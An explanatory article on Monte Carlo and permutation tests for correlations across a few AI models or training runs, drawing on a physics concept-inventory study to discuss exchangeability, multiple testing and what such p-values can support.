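# Monte Carlo permutation tests for correlations across few AI models or few runs

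## What is being tested when two scores correlate across a few models?

A Monte Carlo permutation test assesses whether two sets of scores are related. It measures how closely the scores rise and fall together, shuffles one set at random several thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled scores line up at least as well as the real ones. The test suits researchers who compare AI models because it can be run on even a few models and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. It does require the models to be interchangeable in a particular sense, and most problems with the test come from this requirement.

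In a hypothetical study, a research group tests eight language models on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark measures safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the other measures capability by how often it answers hard science questions correctly. Across the eight models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. The group wants to claim that more capable models tend to be safer. A reviewer asks for a p-value, which the group must then interpret.

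### The statistical terms

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. The usual version, Pearson's, compares each model's two scores, $x_i$ and $y_i$, with the averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ over all the models:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. Spearman's correlation, usually written as ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. The best model on a benchmark is ranked first and the next is ranked second, and the size of the gap between their scores does not affect the result.

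With eight models, a single frontier model could produce the whole correlation, and the size of that correlation can depend heavily on whether it is Pearson's or Spearman's. Suppose seven of the models show no correlation among themselves, and the eighth is four standard deviations above their average on both scores. Pearson's correlation for all eight is then 0.7. Spearman's uses only ranks, so the size of the eighth model's lead doesn't affect it, and it is about 0.33 if the other seven models' ranks are uncorrelated.

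The null hypothesis is the assumption under which a p-value is computed. In this case, the null hypothesis is that the two scores are independent across models, so a model's capability score does not help predict its safety score. *Nothing's plenty* (Conlin, Kuo and Hallinen, 2018) gives a classroom example in which a researcher expects students' attitudes to learning physics to correlate with their course grades, and the null hypothesis is that there is no correlation. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis if an association at least as strong as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time under it.

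That percentage is the p-value. For eight models and a Pearson correlation of 0.7, the textbook formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives about 0.053. So if safety and capability were independent, roughly one such study in nineteen would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often describe it that way. *The Relativity Concept Inventory* (Aslanides and Savage, 2013), the physics education study whose method is at issue here, comes close to this mistake when it calls p-values the probability that correlations arose by chance "rather than from actual properties of the underlying population". The study nevertheless calculates p-values in the usual way, as how often a sample from a population with no correlation would show one at least as strong as the one observed.

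A test's false positive rate is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis. For a valid 5% test, that rate is at most 5%, but running several tests can raise the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of four models compared in pairs, which takes six tests. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%; in the paper's simulation it was about 19%. The same problem arises when a group correlates several safety benchmarks with several capability benchmarks and reports the pair with the strongest result.

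"Monte Carlo" means only that a computer estimates the p-value from random draws instead of working through every possibility. The draws can be shuffles of the real scores or artificial datasets from a probability model, which Aslanides and Savage used. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) used shuffles. It ranked models by how well they forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, then ranked the same models on 33 changes that real organisations had made. The two rankings correlated at 0.92, and 10,000 shuffles gave p = 0.0002, meaning that only one or two shuffles matched the real correlation.

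That p-value is valid only if the models are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that under the null hypothesis, swapping scores between models would give an equally probable dataset. Students who sat an exam separately are fairly close to exchangeable. Two sizes of Llama and one Claude may not be, because the two Llamas are likely to resemble each other on both scores even if safety and capability are unrelated.

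### Four designs behind one scatter plot

What an author can hope to claim from a correlation depends on the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts as one observation. Eight points on a scatter plot don't show what each point represents, and the unit could be any of the following.

| Each point is | Unit of analysis | What the author usually wants to speak about |
|---|---|---|
| one model | the model | other models, including ones nobody has built yet |
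| one saved state of a model during training | the checkpoint | how training of this kind goes in general |
| one repetition of the same recipe | the run | every result the recipe could have produced |
| one question that two models answered | the question | all questions of that sort |

Earlier AI safety papers have correlated scores across models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reduced twelve capability benchmarks to one score per model and computed its Spearman correlation with various safety benchmarks, using 26 chat models for the main language results. MT-Bench, a test of conversational helpfulness that they class as an alignment measure, correlated with capability at 0.787. They concluded that many safety benchmarks largely measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how readily models take up dangerous options, found a correlation of only about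 0.10 between safety and a general measure of model quality, and concluded that greater capability does not by itself make models safer. These results need not conflict, since the benchmarks measure different things.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest real counterpart to the invented study. It compared two agent-safety scores: how often a model recognises harmless transcripts as harmless, and how far it holds back from carrying out harmful tasks. Across seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across eighteen it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Dropping one developer's models from the full set gave correlations between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

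Wang and colleagues are unusually explicit that their unit is a recorded version of a model as a developer's service supplied it, and that their correlations between benchmarks describe a fixed list and are "not population tests". That is a reasonable choice. If the invented group wanted to describe only its own eight models, the correlation of 0.7 would be a fact about them, apart from the noise in each score, and the group could leave out the p-value. The p-value becomes relevant once the group says "more capable models tend to be safer", because that claim includes models it did not test.

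It is hard to define the population of models that a correlation should generalize to. Researchers have no list of language models to sample from, as pollsters have of voters, and the models that matter most to a safety claim may not exist yet. Correlation studies share this problem with research into models' inner workings, where findings often come from one or two models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that the latter field still lacks clear principles for a "representative sample".

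The number of plotted points can also overstate the number of independent observations. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and plotted the hundred combinations. General-knowledge accuracy correlated with the benchmark's cultural-sensitivity score at +0.84, which would be overwhelming evidence of a correlation if the hundred points were independent. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduced the correlation to +0.23. Most of the original correlation came from some models and some languages scoring higher on both measures, and there were only ten of each.

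Plots of checkpoints are even more impressive, because a training run can save the model's state hundreds of times and researchers can run both tests on each saved state. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) includes such a plot from a single run, with one point per pass through the training data. Several geometric measures of the network correlated with test accuracy at about 0.97 to 0.98. The paper interprets this as a sign that the measures track training progress within a run. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim than the correlations suggest, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

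*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) handles the same sort of data differently, computing a correlation across the checkpoints of each run and then averaging over runs. It treats runs, not the checkpoints within them, as independent observations. If all 90 of 90 runs show a positive correlation, the 95% interval for the share of all such runs that would show one has a lower end of 96%. The population is then training runs of that kind, rather than moments in one model's training.

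A "run" can mean a repeat of the evaluation or a repeat of the training. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe pictures in the training data affect image generators, measured the two separately. It trained five models on each of two training sets, using different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a computer's random choices), and generated images from each model with five more seeds. When 1.21% of the training data was unsafe, image generation accounted for half of the variance in the unsafe-image rate and training for 6%. When none of the data was unsafe, training accounted for 55%, so repeating only the image generation would have missed most of the variation.

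The same is true of text models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 1,000-question benchmark had a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

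If the invented study's eight points were eight training runs of the same recipe, the data, design and developer would be constant. A correlation of 0.7 would then mean that the runs that happened to come out more capable also tended to come out safer. That would have little bearing on whether the next generation of models will be safer than this one.

In the remaining design, each point is a question that two models both answered, and the axes are the two models' scores on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so that a score can be used to estimate a skill and not just performance on those particular questions. A positive correlation in this design means that the two models tend to do worse on the same questions. Miller uses this correlation when comparing models, because the more strongly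 their question scores correlate, the more precisely a shared set of questions measures the gap between them. The sample often has hundreds or thousands of points, but these are questions, and all the scores come from the same two models.

### Models as students

Aslanides and Savage tested an exam on special relativity by looking at which questions tended to be answered right or wrong together. Sixty-three students at the Australian National University answered its 24 multiple-choice questions after a three-week course. The same approach can be applied to AI by replacing students with models and exam questions with benchmark questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treat language models as the test-takers, prompts as the items, and a safe response as a correct answer. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely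 a Measurement Artifact* (2026) likewise treats each of 56 models as one respondent to a personality questionnaire.

The vocabulary of human testing applies easily to AI models, but AI studies have far fewer test-takers for each question. Aslanides and Savage call their sample small, yet it had between two and three students for every question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gathered 192 models, a very large number for this field, and had 5,255 prompts, or about 27 for every model. The human comparison group in the study of personality questionnaires numbered 20,993. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes psychological testing as needing many test-takers and AI benchmarks as relying on many questions. A model's benchmark score therefore tends to be a fairly steady average over many questions. Each dot on the plot sits close to where it should, but the plot has very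 few dots.

These correlations commonly use five to twenty models, so a class considered small in physics education would be a large sample here. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models for a headline correlation between capability and forecasting quality, and ten when they looked at OpenAI's models alone. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, and rightly calls the result inconclusive.

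How the test-takers were selected also matters. Aslanides and Savage assume that their class is a random sample from a larger population, perhaps all students who have taken or will take a similar course. That assumption is debatable, but the students are at least separate individuals. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave questionnaires about the nature of the world to eight models, ten times each, so their study is the same size as the invented one. They treat the ten administrations as repeated measures of one subject, which gives them eight subjects, not eighty. They add that the eight "are not independent draws" because the models share training data and methods.

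The reviewer's request for a p-value raises the questions of whether eight models are enough to tell a real relation from luck and whether their scores can validly be shuffled among them. Progress on one question may not help with the other. For example, the group could go from eight models to twenty by adding smaller and larger versions of those it already has, but this larger sample would weaken the case for shuffling.

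## How did physics education researchers test correlations in a class of 63?

Aslanides and Savage had 63 students, more than the other group's eight models, but they also had far more correlations to judge. Their test, the Relativity Concept Inventory, has 24 questions, which make 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Some pairs will correlate by chance in a class that size, so they used simulation to identify correlations strong enough that they were unlikely to be due to chance.

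### The inventory and its 276 pairs

A concept inventory tests whether students understand the main ideas of a subject. Teachers often give it before and after a course to see what the course changed. *Teaching and learning special relativity theory in secondary and lower undergraduate education* (2020), a literature review, found no inventory for special relativity other than Aslanides and Savage's. They asked thirty experts about fourteen draft concepts and kept nine, including time dilation (a moving clock runs slow) and the relativity of simultaneity (two events can happen at the same time for one observer but not for another).

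Of the 99 students enrolled, 70 took the test before the relativity teaching and 63 took it afterwards. The average score rose from 56% to 71%. The main analysis uses the scores from the second sitting.

Two questions on the same concept should correlate, because a student who understands the concept should get both right. The nine concepts give 25 such pairs. A strong correlation between questions on different concepts would need some other explanation.

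If no two questions were related, about 14 of the 276 pairs would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Aslanides and Savage therefore argued for a threshold of 1/276, or about 0.004, at which about one pair would pass by chance on average. They reported their results at a stricter threshold of 0.001, which lowers that average to about 0.3.

This argument limits the average number of false positives, which differs from the chance of getting any. If the 276 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 63% at a threshold of 1/276 and 24% at 0.001. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would keep that chance below 5% with a threshold of about 0.00018 here. The looser threshold is reasonable for a teacher looking for questions that deserve a second look, since a false lead does little harm. It would be harder to defend in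 a paper whose main claim is one correlation picked from many.

### Simulating a class in which two questions are unrelated

In the paper's simplest simulation, Aslanides and Savage generated classes of 70 students who chose every answer at random. The class averages clustered around 36%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The real class had averaged 56% before the course, about twenty standard deviations higher, so its students were not just guessing.

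The simulation for a pair of questions works the same way but uses a different model. A student can get both questions right, both wrong, only the first right or only the second right. The model gives these outcomes probabilities $p_{11}$, $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$, in that order. To simulate a class, a computer uses these probabilities to draw an outcome independently for each of 63 students, then counts how many students have each outcome.

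The four probabilities add up to 1, so three more numbers determine them: the success rates on the two questions, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the correlation $r$ between the answers. The probability of getting both right is

$$p_{11} = P_1P_2 + r\sqrt{P_1(1-P_1)\,P_2(1-P_2)}$$

and the others follow by subtraction. For example, $p_{10} = P_1 - p_{11}$. The success rates come from the real class, while the researcher chooses the correlation. Setting it to zero gives the null hypothesis, under which the chance of getting both right is simply $P_1P_2$.

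The test then has four steps:

1. Work out the four probabilities from the two observed success rates and a correlation of zero.
2. Draw 63 simulated students and calculate the correlation between their answers.
3. Repeat this until there are 20,000 simulated classes.
4. Find the share of those classes with a correlation at least as high as the real one. This is the Monte Carlo p-value, and it is one-sided because it ignores strong negative correlations.

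This method is a model-based simulation rather than a permutation test, because it doesn't shuffle the real answers. It takes only the success rates and the number of students from the real class.

### Questions 5 and 6

Questions 5 and 6 are about time dilation. Abbey flies past Brendan in a fast spaceship, and each sends two light pulses to the other, a nanosecond apart by the sender's clock. Students have to work out how far apart the pulses are by the receiver's clock. Both answers are more than a nanosecond, since each observer finds that the other's clock runs slow.

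After the course, the success rates were 0.83 and 0.78, and the correlation was 0.56. The paper doesn't report the underlying counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits these figures.

| Outcome | Average simulated class | Real class |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40.4 | 46 |
| Only question 5 right | 11.6 | 6 |
| Only question 6 right | 8.6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 2.4 | 8 |

The paper gives the p-value as less than 5 in 100,000. If even one of the 20,000 simulated classes had reached a correlation of 0.56, the p-value would have been at least 5 in 100,000, so none can have reached it.

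The textbook formula for normally distributed scores would have given a p-value of about 1 in a million, which is much too small. In the simulated classes, only two or three students get both questions wrong on average, and a count with such a low average reaches eight more often than it would under a normal distribution. This supports the paper's claim that simulation is particularly useful for small samples. Simulation makes the p-value more accurate, but it can't make a weak correlation easier to detect.

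Shuffling would give a slightly different answer. Eleven students got question 5 wrong and 14 got question 6 wrong, and a shuffle changes only how many students belong to both groups. In the real class, eight did. The chance of eight or more comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how much two randomly chosen groups overlap:

$$p = \sum_{k=8}^{11} \frac{\binom{14}{k}\binom{49}{11-k}}{\binom{63}{11}} \approx 0.000094$$

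Shuffling gives a p-value of about 9 in 100,000, compared with the paper's figure of less than 5. Part of the reason is that shuffling keeps the totals fixed. Every shuffled class has 52 right answers to question 5 and 49 to question 6, so the possible correlations are about 0.10 apart. The real class's correlation, 0.56, is one of these values, and shuffled classes that match it exactly account for 9.0 of the 9.4 in 100,000. In the simulated classes, the totals vary. Many combinations of totals don't allow a correlation close to 0.56, so a class has to reach the next possible value above it, which is rarer. Letting the totals vary reduces the p-value to about 4 in 100,000.

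Statisticians have argued for decades about which calculation is right. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, trace much of the dispute to whether a study fixes both sets of totals in advance, only one, or neither. Nobody decided beforehand how many students would answer question 5 correctly, which favours the simulation's model. But defenders of fixed totals argue that the totals carry almost no information about whether the answers are related, so holding them fixed loses little.

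The choice matters more when the evidence is weaker. In an example from Choi and colleagues, one treatment has one success in ten and another has five in ten, and standard methods produce p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. They add that the fixed-total test is conservative, meaning it rejects true null hypotheses less often than its nominal rate, mainly because so few outcomes are possible. One remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. For questions 5 and 6 it is 4.9 in 100,000, close to the figure with varying totals.

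The number of draws also limits the precision of the published figure. If the true p-value were 9.4 in 100,000, about two of 20,000 simulated classes would reach 0.56 on average, and there would be a 15% chance that none did. The paper's 20,000 draws are therefore too few to distinguish a p-value of 4 in 100,000 from one of 9 in 100,000. Both are far below 0.001, so the conclusion about this pair is the same.

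### Seven correlations, and what student ability explains

Seven of the 276 pairs had a p-value of 0.001 or less, while chance alone would produce about 0.3 such pairs on average. The last column of the table shows the result of a second analysis, which removed the effect of student ability.

| Questions | Concepts | Correlation | p-value | Significant after removing ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
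| 1 and 2 | Inertial frames | 0.56 | < 0.00005 | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Time dilation | 0.56 | < 0.00005 | Yes |
| 11 and 12 | Simultaneity | 0.44 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 3 and 9 | Speed of light; adding velocities | 0.43 | 0.0003 | No |
| 15 and 22 | Simultaneity; causality | 0.44 | 0.0005 | No |
| 2 and 7 | Inertial frames; time dilation | 0.39 | 0.0007 | No |
| 9 and 22 | Adding velocities; causality | 0.38 | 0.0009 | No |

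Aslanides and Savage had expected the first three correlations but not the other four. Those four could still be real, because strong students tend to do better than weak ones on most questions, so even questions with nothing else in common will correlate. The average correlation over all 276 pairs was 0.1, whereas for a class this size it should have been within about 0.02 of zero if all the answers were unrelated. The null hypothesis of zero correlation was therefore false for many pairs, for a reason that has little to do with relativity. General capability could make two AI benchmarks correlate in the same way.

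To remove the effect of ability, the researchers used item response theory, which models the chance that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. They chose its simplest version, the Rasch model, which gives each student $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_j-b_i}}{1+e^{\theta_j-b_i}}$$

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the student's ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the class's answers most probable.

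The residual is the student's score on the question, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus this predicted chance. A student with an 88% chance of answering correctly has a residual of 0.12 after a right answer and −0.88 after a wrong one. For each pair of questions, Aslanides and Savage multiplied each student's two residuals together and averaged the products over the class. A positive average means that students who did better than predicted on one question tended to do so on the other.

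For questions 5 and 6, the average product was 0.08. The correlation of 0.56 is on a different scale because it is also divided by the spread of the answers. Before that division, the raw figure for this pair is 0.088, so taking out ability hardly changed it.

Aslanides and Savage tested these residuals without simulation, counting a pair as significant if its average was more than three standard deviations from the mean. The 276 averages formed roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Five pairs met this threshold, including the three positive correlations the researchers had expected, between questions 1 and 2, 5 and 6, and 11 and 12.

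The other two pairs were negatively related. One was questions 7 and 8, which was surprising because both test time dilation. Question 7 asks whether a person could in principle cross the galaxy within a lifetime, and unusually, more confident students tended to do worse on it. The other pair was questions 23 and 24, which have no obvious connection. Question 24 was the only one that students did worse on after the course, and the researchers recommended dropping it.

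They concluded that ability explains the four unexpected correlations. This is probably mostly right, but these pairs only fell below a threshold, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that a non-significant correlation doesn't show that there is no correlation. The concepts are also partly related. For instance, the rule for adding velocities follows from the constancy of the speed of light, so questions 3 and 9 could have a real connection.

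The correlations in the three surviving pairs may not be due only to a shared concept. In each pair, both questions share an introduction that describes a scene, and students who misread the scene could get both wrong without misunderstanding the physics. Five of the 25 same-concept pairs have a shared introduction, and all three surviving pairs are among them. Other inventories have the same problem. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) found that many of the most strongly correlated questions in a well-known mechanics test shared an introduction. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found a residual correlation of 0.51 between two astronomy questions where the answer to one affected the answer to the next.

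There is some evidence that the concept also matters for questions 5 and 6, whose correlation before the course was −0.25 (p = 0.02). Aslanides and Savage suggest that many students thought if Brendan finds Abbey's clock slow, Abbey must find Brendan's fast. A student who believes this will tend to get one question right and the other wrong. The two questions shared a scene both before and after the course, so the scene can't explain why their correlation changed sign. A p-value of 0.02 would be weak evidence if the researchers had picked this pair as the most striking of 276, but the two questions were an obvious pair to examine.

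Residuals on different questions also tend to be slightly negatively related, even when the Rasch model is correct. If a student gets question 5 right by luck, the model's estimate of that student's ability goes up, and so do its predictions for the other questions, so the student's residuals on those questions tend to be lower. The published figures show signs of this bias. In them, 0.08 is 4.0 standard deviations above the mean but −0.083 is only 3.6 below it, which puts the mean at about −0.006 instead of zero.

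Many researchers divide by the spread of the residuals to get a proper correlation, then apply a fixed cut-off. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), for example, looked more closely at pairs of questions whose correlation was above 0.2 or below −0.2. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, showed that no single cut-off is right for every dataset, because the correlations that arise by chance depend on the number of people, questions and answer categories. They recommend simulating many datasets from the fitted Rasch model and calculating the residual correlations in each.

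In their example, teachers rated 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine kinds of hyperactive or impulsive behaviour. The largest residual correlation was 0.34, between blurting out answers and having difficulty waiting for a turn. In 95% of the simulated datasets, the largest residual correlation was at most 0.19, so the two ratings had something in common beyond general hyperactivity.

Christensen and colleagues also used model-based simulation, but with a more useful null hypothesis. They simulated people whose answers are related only through the trait that the whole test measures, whereas Aslanides and Savage first simulated students for whom the two questions had nothing in common. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar simulation to check whether the criteria in an AI grading rubric overlap. *Testing the Local Independence Assumption of the Rasch Model* (2020) presents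 two tests that suit small datasets and don't require estimates of the questions' difficulties.

### Simulating a strong correlation to rule it out

Only three of the 25 same-concept pairs passed the first test, which surprised Aslanides and Savage. The small class size partly explains this result. The weakest correlation to pass at 0.001 was 0.38, so with 63 students the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four.

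They therefore describe a way to use the simulation in reverse. The researcher sets the model's correlation to a strong value that the theory predicts, instead of zero. The p-value is then the share of simulated classes whose correlation is no higher than the real class's. If that share is small enough, the researcher can rule out the strong correlation.

The paper gives no worked example, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose half the class gets each of two questions right, and the observed correlation between the questions is 0.1. If the true correlation were 0.5, fewer than one class in a thousand would show a correlation this low, so 0.5 is not credible. If it were 0.3, about one class in twenty would, which is borderline. The data would be compatible with anything from no correlation to a modest one.

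Researchers who use an AI evaluation to claim that safety and capability are unrelated need a calculation like this. A p-value above 0.05 shows only that the data are compatible with no correlation, and the same data may also be compatible with a strong one.

The assumed correlation also has to be possible given the questions' success rates. Two questions can correlate perfectly only if the same number of students get each one right. Given their success rates, questions 5 and 6 can have a correlation of at most 0.86. Only 54% of the class got question 7 right, so its correlation with a question that 98% got right could be at most about 0.15. A weak correlation between two such questions is not evidence that they test different things.

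Aslanides and Savage also mention, but did not use, a Bayesian approach that would give each correlation a prior probability. A researcher would then need less evidence to accept a correlation between two time-dilation questions than between two questions with no apparent connection.

### What the simulation assumes

The p-values depend on several assumptions about the students. Aslanides and Savage write that such models simplify how students respond and that their estimates "must be treated with care".

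The random-sample assumption is doubtful. Of the 99 enrolled students, 36 did not take the second test, which did not count towards their marks, and those who did may have been keener or more able. The class was also unusually strong, with a median university admission score of 95 out of a possible 99.95. All 63 students had taken the same course, so we can't tell from the data whether the same questions would correlate under a different teacher. PhysPort, a website that provides physics tests to teachers, still gives this one class's results as typical on its page *Relativity Concept Inventory (RCI)*.

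The model also uses the observed success rates as the population's true rates. The 78% for question 6 has a standard error of about five percentage points, which the simulation does not account for. This matters little for a pair as strongly correlated as 5 and 6, but it could move a borderline result to either side of the significance threshold.

The simulation doesn't require students to be equally able. If the researcher picks students at random from a mixed population, the four probabilities describe the mixture, and differences between students appear as a correlation between the questions. Gender may have contributed to the correlation in this way. Eighteen of the 63 students were women, and the success rates of men and women differed by at least 27 percentage points on both question 1 and question 2. If both gaps favoured men, as the overall scores did, they alone would add at least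 0.06 to the correlation between the two questions. That correlation would be real, but the simulation could not identify its cause.

Finally, the model assumes that each student's answers are independent of other students' answers. The students took the test individually, but they had discussed relativity in small tutorial groups. If some groups came away with a shared misunderstanding that affected both questions, the 63 students would provide less evidence than 63 independent ones, and the p-values would be too small. *Modernizing use of regression models in physics education research* (2018) recommends hierarchical models for data grouped like this, since they don't require every student to be independent. A simulation could also include such groups, or families of related AI models, but the researcher would have to specify how strongly their members resemble each other.

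## How does a permutation test of a correlation work, and what does it assume?

Aslanides and Savage had to specify how a student's two answers arise before they could simulate a class. A permutation test doesn't require such a model because it shuffles the real scores, but it assumes that every ordering of those scores is equally likely under the null hypothesis.

### From cups of tea to benchmark scores

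The idea goes back to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935, retold in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025). A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so someone guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70, or about 0.014. That would be the p-value if the colleague sorted them all correctly.

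Two years later, Edwin Pitman showed that the same reasoning works for scores with any distribution and can test whether two sets of scores are independent, according to the history that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) give in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. For the invented study of eight models, the procedure is:

1. Choose a measure of correlation before looking at the scores, and decide whether to count only positive correlations or both directions.
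2. Calculate the correlation between the real capability and safety scores.
3. Leave the capability scores where they are, put the safety scores in each of the 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and calculate the correlation for each order.
4. Find the share of orders, including the real one, with a correlation at least as high as the real one. This is the one-sided p-value. A two-sided test ignores the signs and compares sizes.

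With four models, the test can be done by hand. Suppose their capability scores are 40, 50, 60 and 70, and their safety scores, in the same order, are 60, 75, 70 and 90. The correlation is 0.88. Of the 24 possible orders of the safety scores, only 60, 70, 75, 90 gives a higher correlation, 0.98. Counting the observed order, the one-sided p-value is 2/24, or about 0.083. Two other orders have correlations of −0.88 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17.

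### What exchangeability means

Fisher put the cups in random order, so every order was equally probable by design. Nobody hands out safety scores to language models by lot. The invented group has to assume that its scores are exchangeable, so that they behave as if someone had. Formally, scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ are exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$,

$$(Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \overset{d}{=} (Y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Y_{\sigma(n)})$$

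where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two lists have the same joint probability distribution.

Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable scores can be dependent. An example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one black and one white marble. Someone draws a marble at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The draws are dependent, since drawing a black marble makes the next one more likely to be black. But they are also exchangeable. In three draws, for example, each possible order of two blacks and a white has probability 1/12, and the same symmetry holds for longer sequences. Likewise, if a lenient grader raised all eight models' safety scores by the same unknown amount, the scores would be dependent but could still be exchangeable.

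Exchangeability fails when something about the models makes one order of the scores more probable than another. If researchers know that the eighth model is much larger than the others, and size raises the score, the eighth score is probably the highest. Similar models, such as two Llamas, also break exchangeability, even when every model's score has the same distribution. If the Llamas are first and second in the list, the first two scores tend to be close. A shuffle that moves the second score to fifth place makes the first and fifth scores close instead, which is less probable than the original order.

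### Why the p-value is valid

Let $x$ be the list of capability scores, $y$ the list of safety scores and $y_\sigma$ the safety scores in another order. The p-value is

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\#\{\sigma : r(x,y_\sigma) \ge r(x,y)\}}{n!}$$

where # means "the number of". The proof that this is a valid p-value has two steps, and the first involves no probability at all.

We can compute a p-value for each of the $n!$ orders of the safety scores by treating that order as the observed one. Each order's correlation is compared with the same list of $n!$ correlations. If there are no ties, the order with the highest correlation gets a p-value of $1/n!$, the next gets $2/n!$, and so on, so at most 5% of the orders can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only reduce that share, because tied orders all get the largest of the p-values they would otherwise have had.

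The second step uses the null hypothesis. Suppose that shuffling the safety scores doesn't change the joint distribution of the two lists, so that $(X, Y_\sigma)$ has the same distribution as $(X, Y)$. Then the real order is equally likely to be any of the $n!$ orders, and its correlation is equally likely to hold any rank among them. For any threshold $\alpha$,

$$P\big(p(X,Y) \le \alpha\big) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} P\big(p(X,Y_\sigma) \le \alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

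The equality holds because every term in the sum is the same. The inequality holds because, for any scores, at most a share $\alpha$ of the orders have a p-value that low.

The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a large sample, and it holds for Pearson's correlation, Spearman's or any other statistic. However, researchers have to choose the statistic in advance. If they calculate both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations and report whichever has the smaller p-value, the guarantee no longer applies.

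The first step works only if every order is compared with the same list of correlations. This requires the set of shuffles to be a group, meaning that applying one shuffle in the set after another always gives a shuffle in the set. If a researcher removed the shuffles in which some model keeps its own score because they looked insufficiently mixed, the remaining set wouldn't be a group. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, discuss a similar mistake in several published papers. These papers compared two samples using only "balanced" permutations, in which each new sample takes half its members from each old one, and the resulting tests produced too many false positives.

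### One exchangeable set of scores is enough

If the whole list of capability scores is independent of the whole list of safety scores, the test requires only one of the lists to be exchangeable. Explanations of the test often make the stronger assumption that the pairs of scores are independent draws from one distribution.

The proof is short. Suppose the safety scores are exchangeable. For any sets of outcomes $A$ and $B$,

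$$P(X \in A,\, Y_\sigma \in B) = P(X \in A)\,P(Y_\sigma \in B) = P(X \in A)\,P(Y \in B) = P(X \in A,\, Y \in B)$$

The first and last steps use the independence of the two lists, and the middle step uses the exchangeability of $Y$. So shuffling the safety scores leaves the joint distribution unchanged, which is all the validity proof requires. The argument doesn't restrict the capability scores, which could rise steadily with model size or come in tight clusters. Angelopoulos and colleagues state their theorem for independent pairs, but their proof fixes one list and uses only the exchangeability of the other.

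It also doesn't matter which list the computer shuffles. Reordering the safety scores produces the same pairs as applying the inverse reordering to the capability scores, so both tests compare the observed correlation with the same $n!$ values. A group that believes its capability scores are exchangeable but doubts that its safety scores are can shuffle either list.

The test can give false positives when neither list of scores is exchangeable. In an extreme case, the eight models come from two families of four, and on each benchmark, all models in a family have the same score. The plot then has only two distinct points, so the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, even if safety and capability are unrelated across families. A shuffle gives a perfect correlation only if it keeps the two families intact, which happens in 2 of the 70 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four.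 The two-sided p-value is therefore always 2/70, or about 0.029, so the test always rejects a true null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

Listing the models in random order first would not help, because each model's two scores would move together and members of a family would still have similar scores on both benchmarks. Shuffling only one benchmark's scores breaks up the families on that benchmark but leaves them intact on the other, a pattern that never occurs in the real data.

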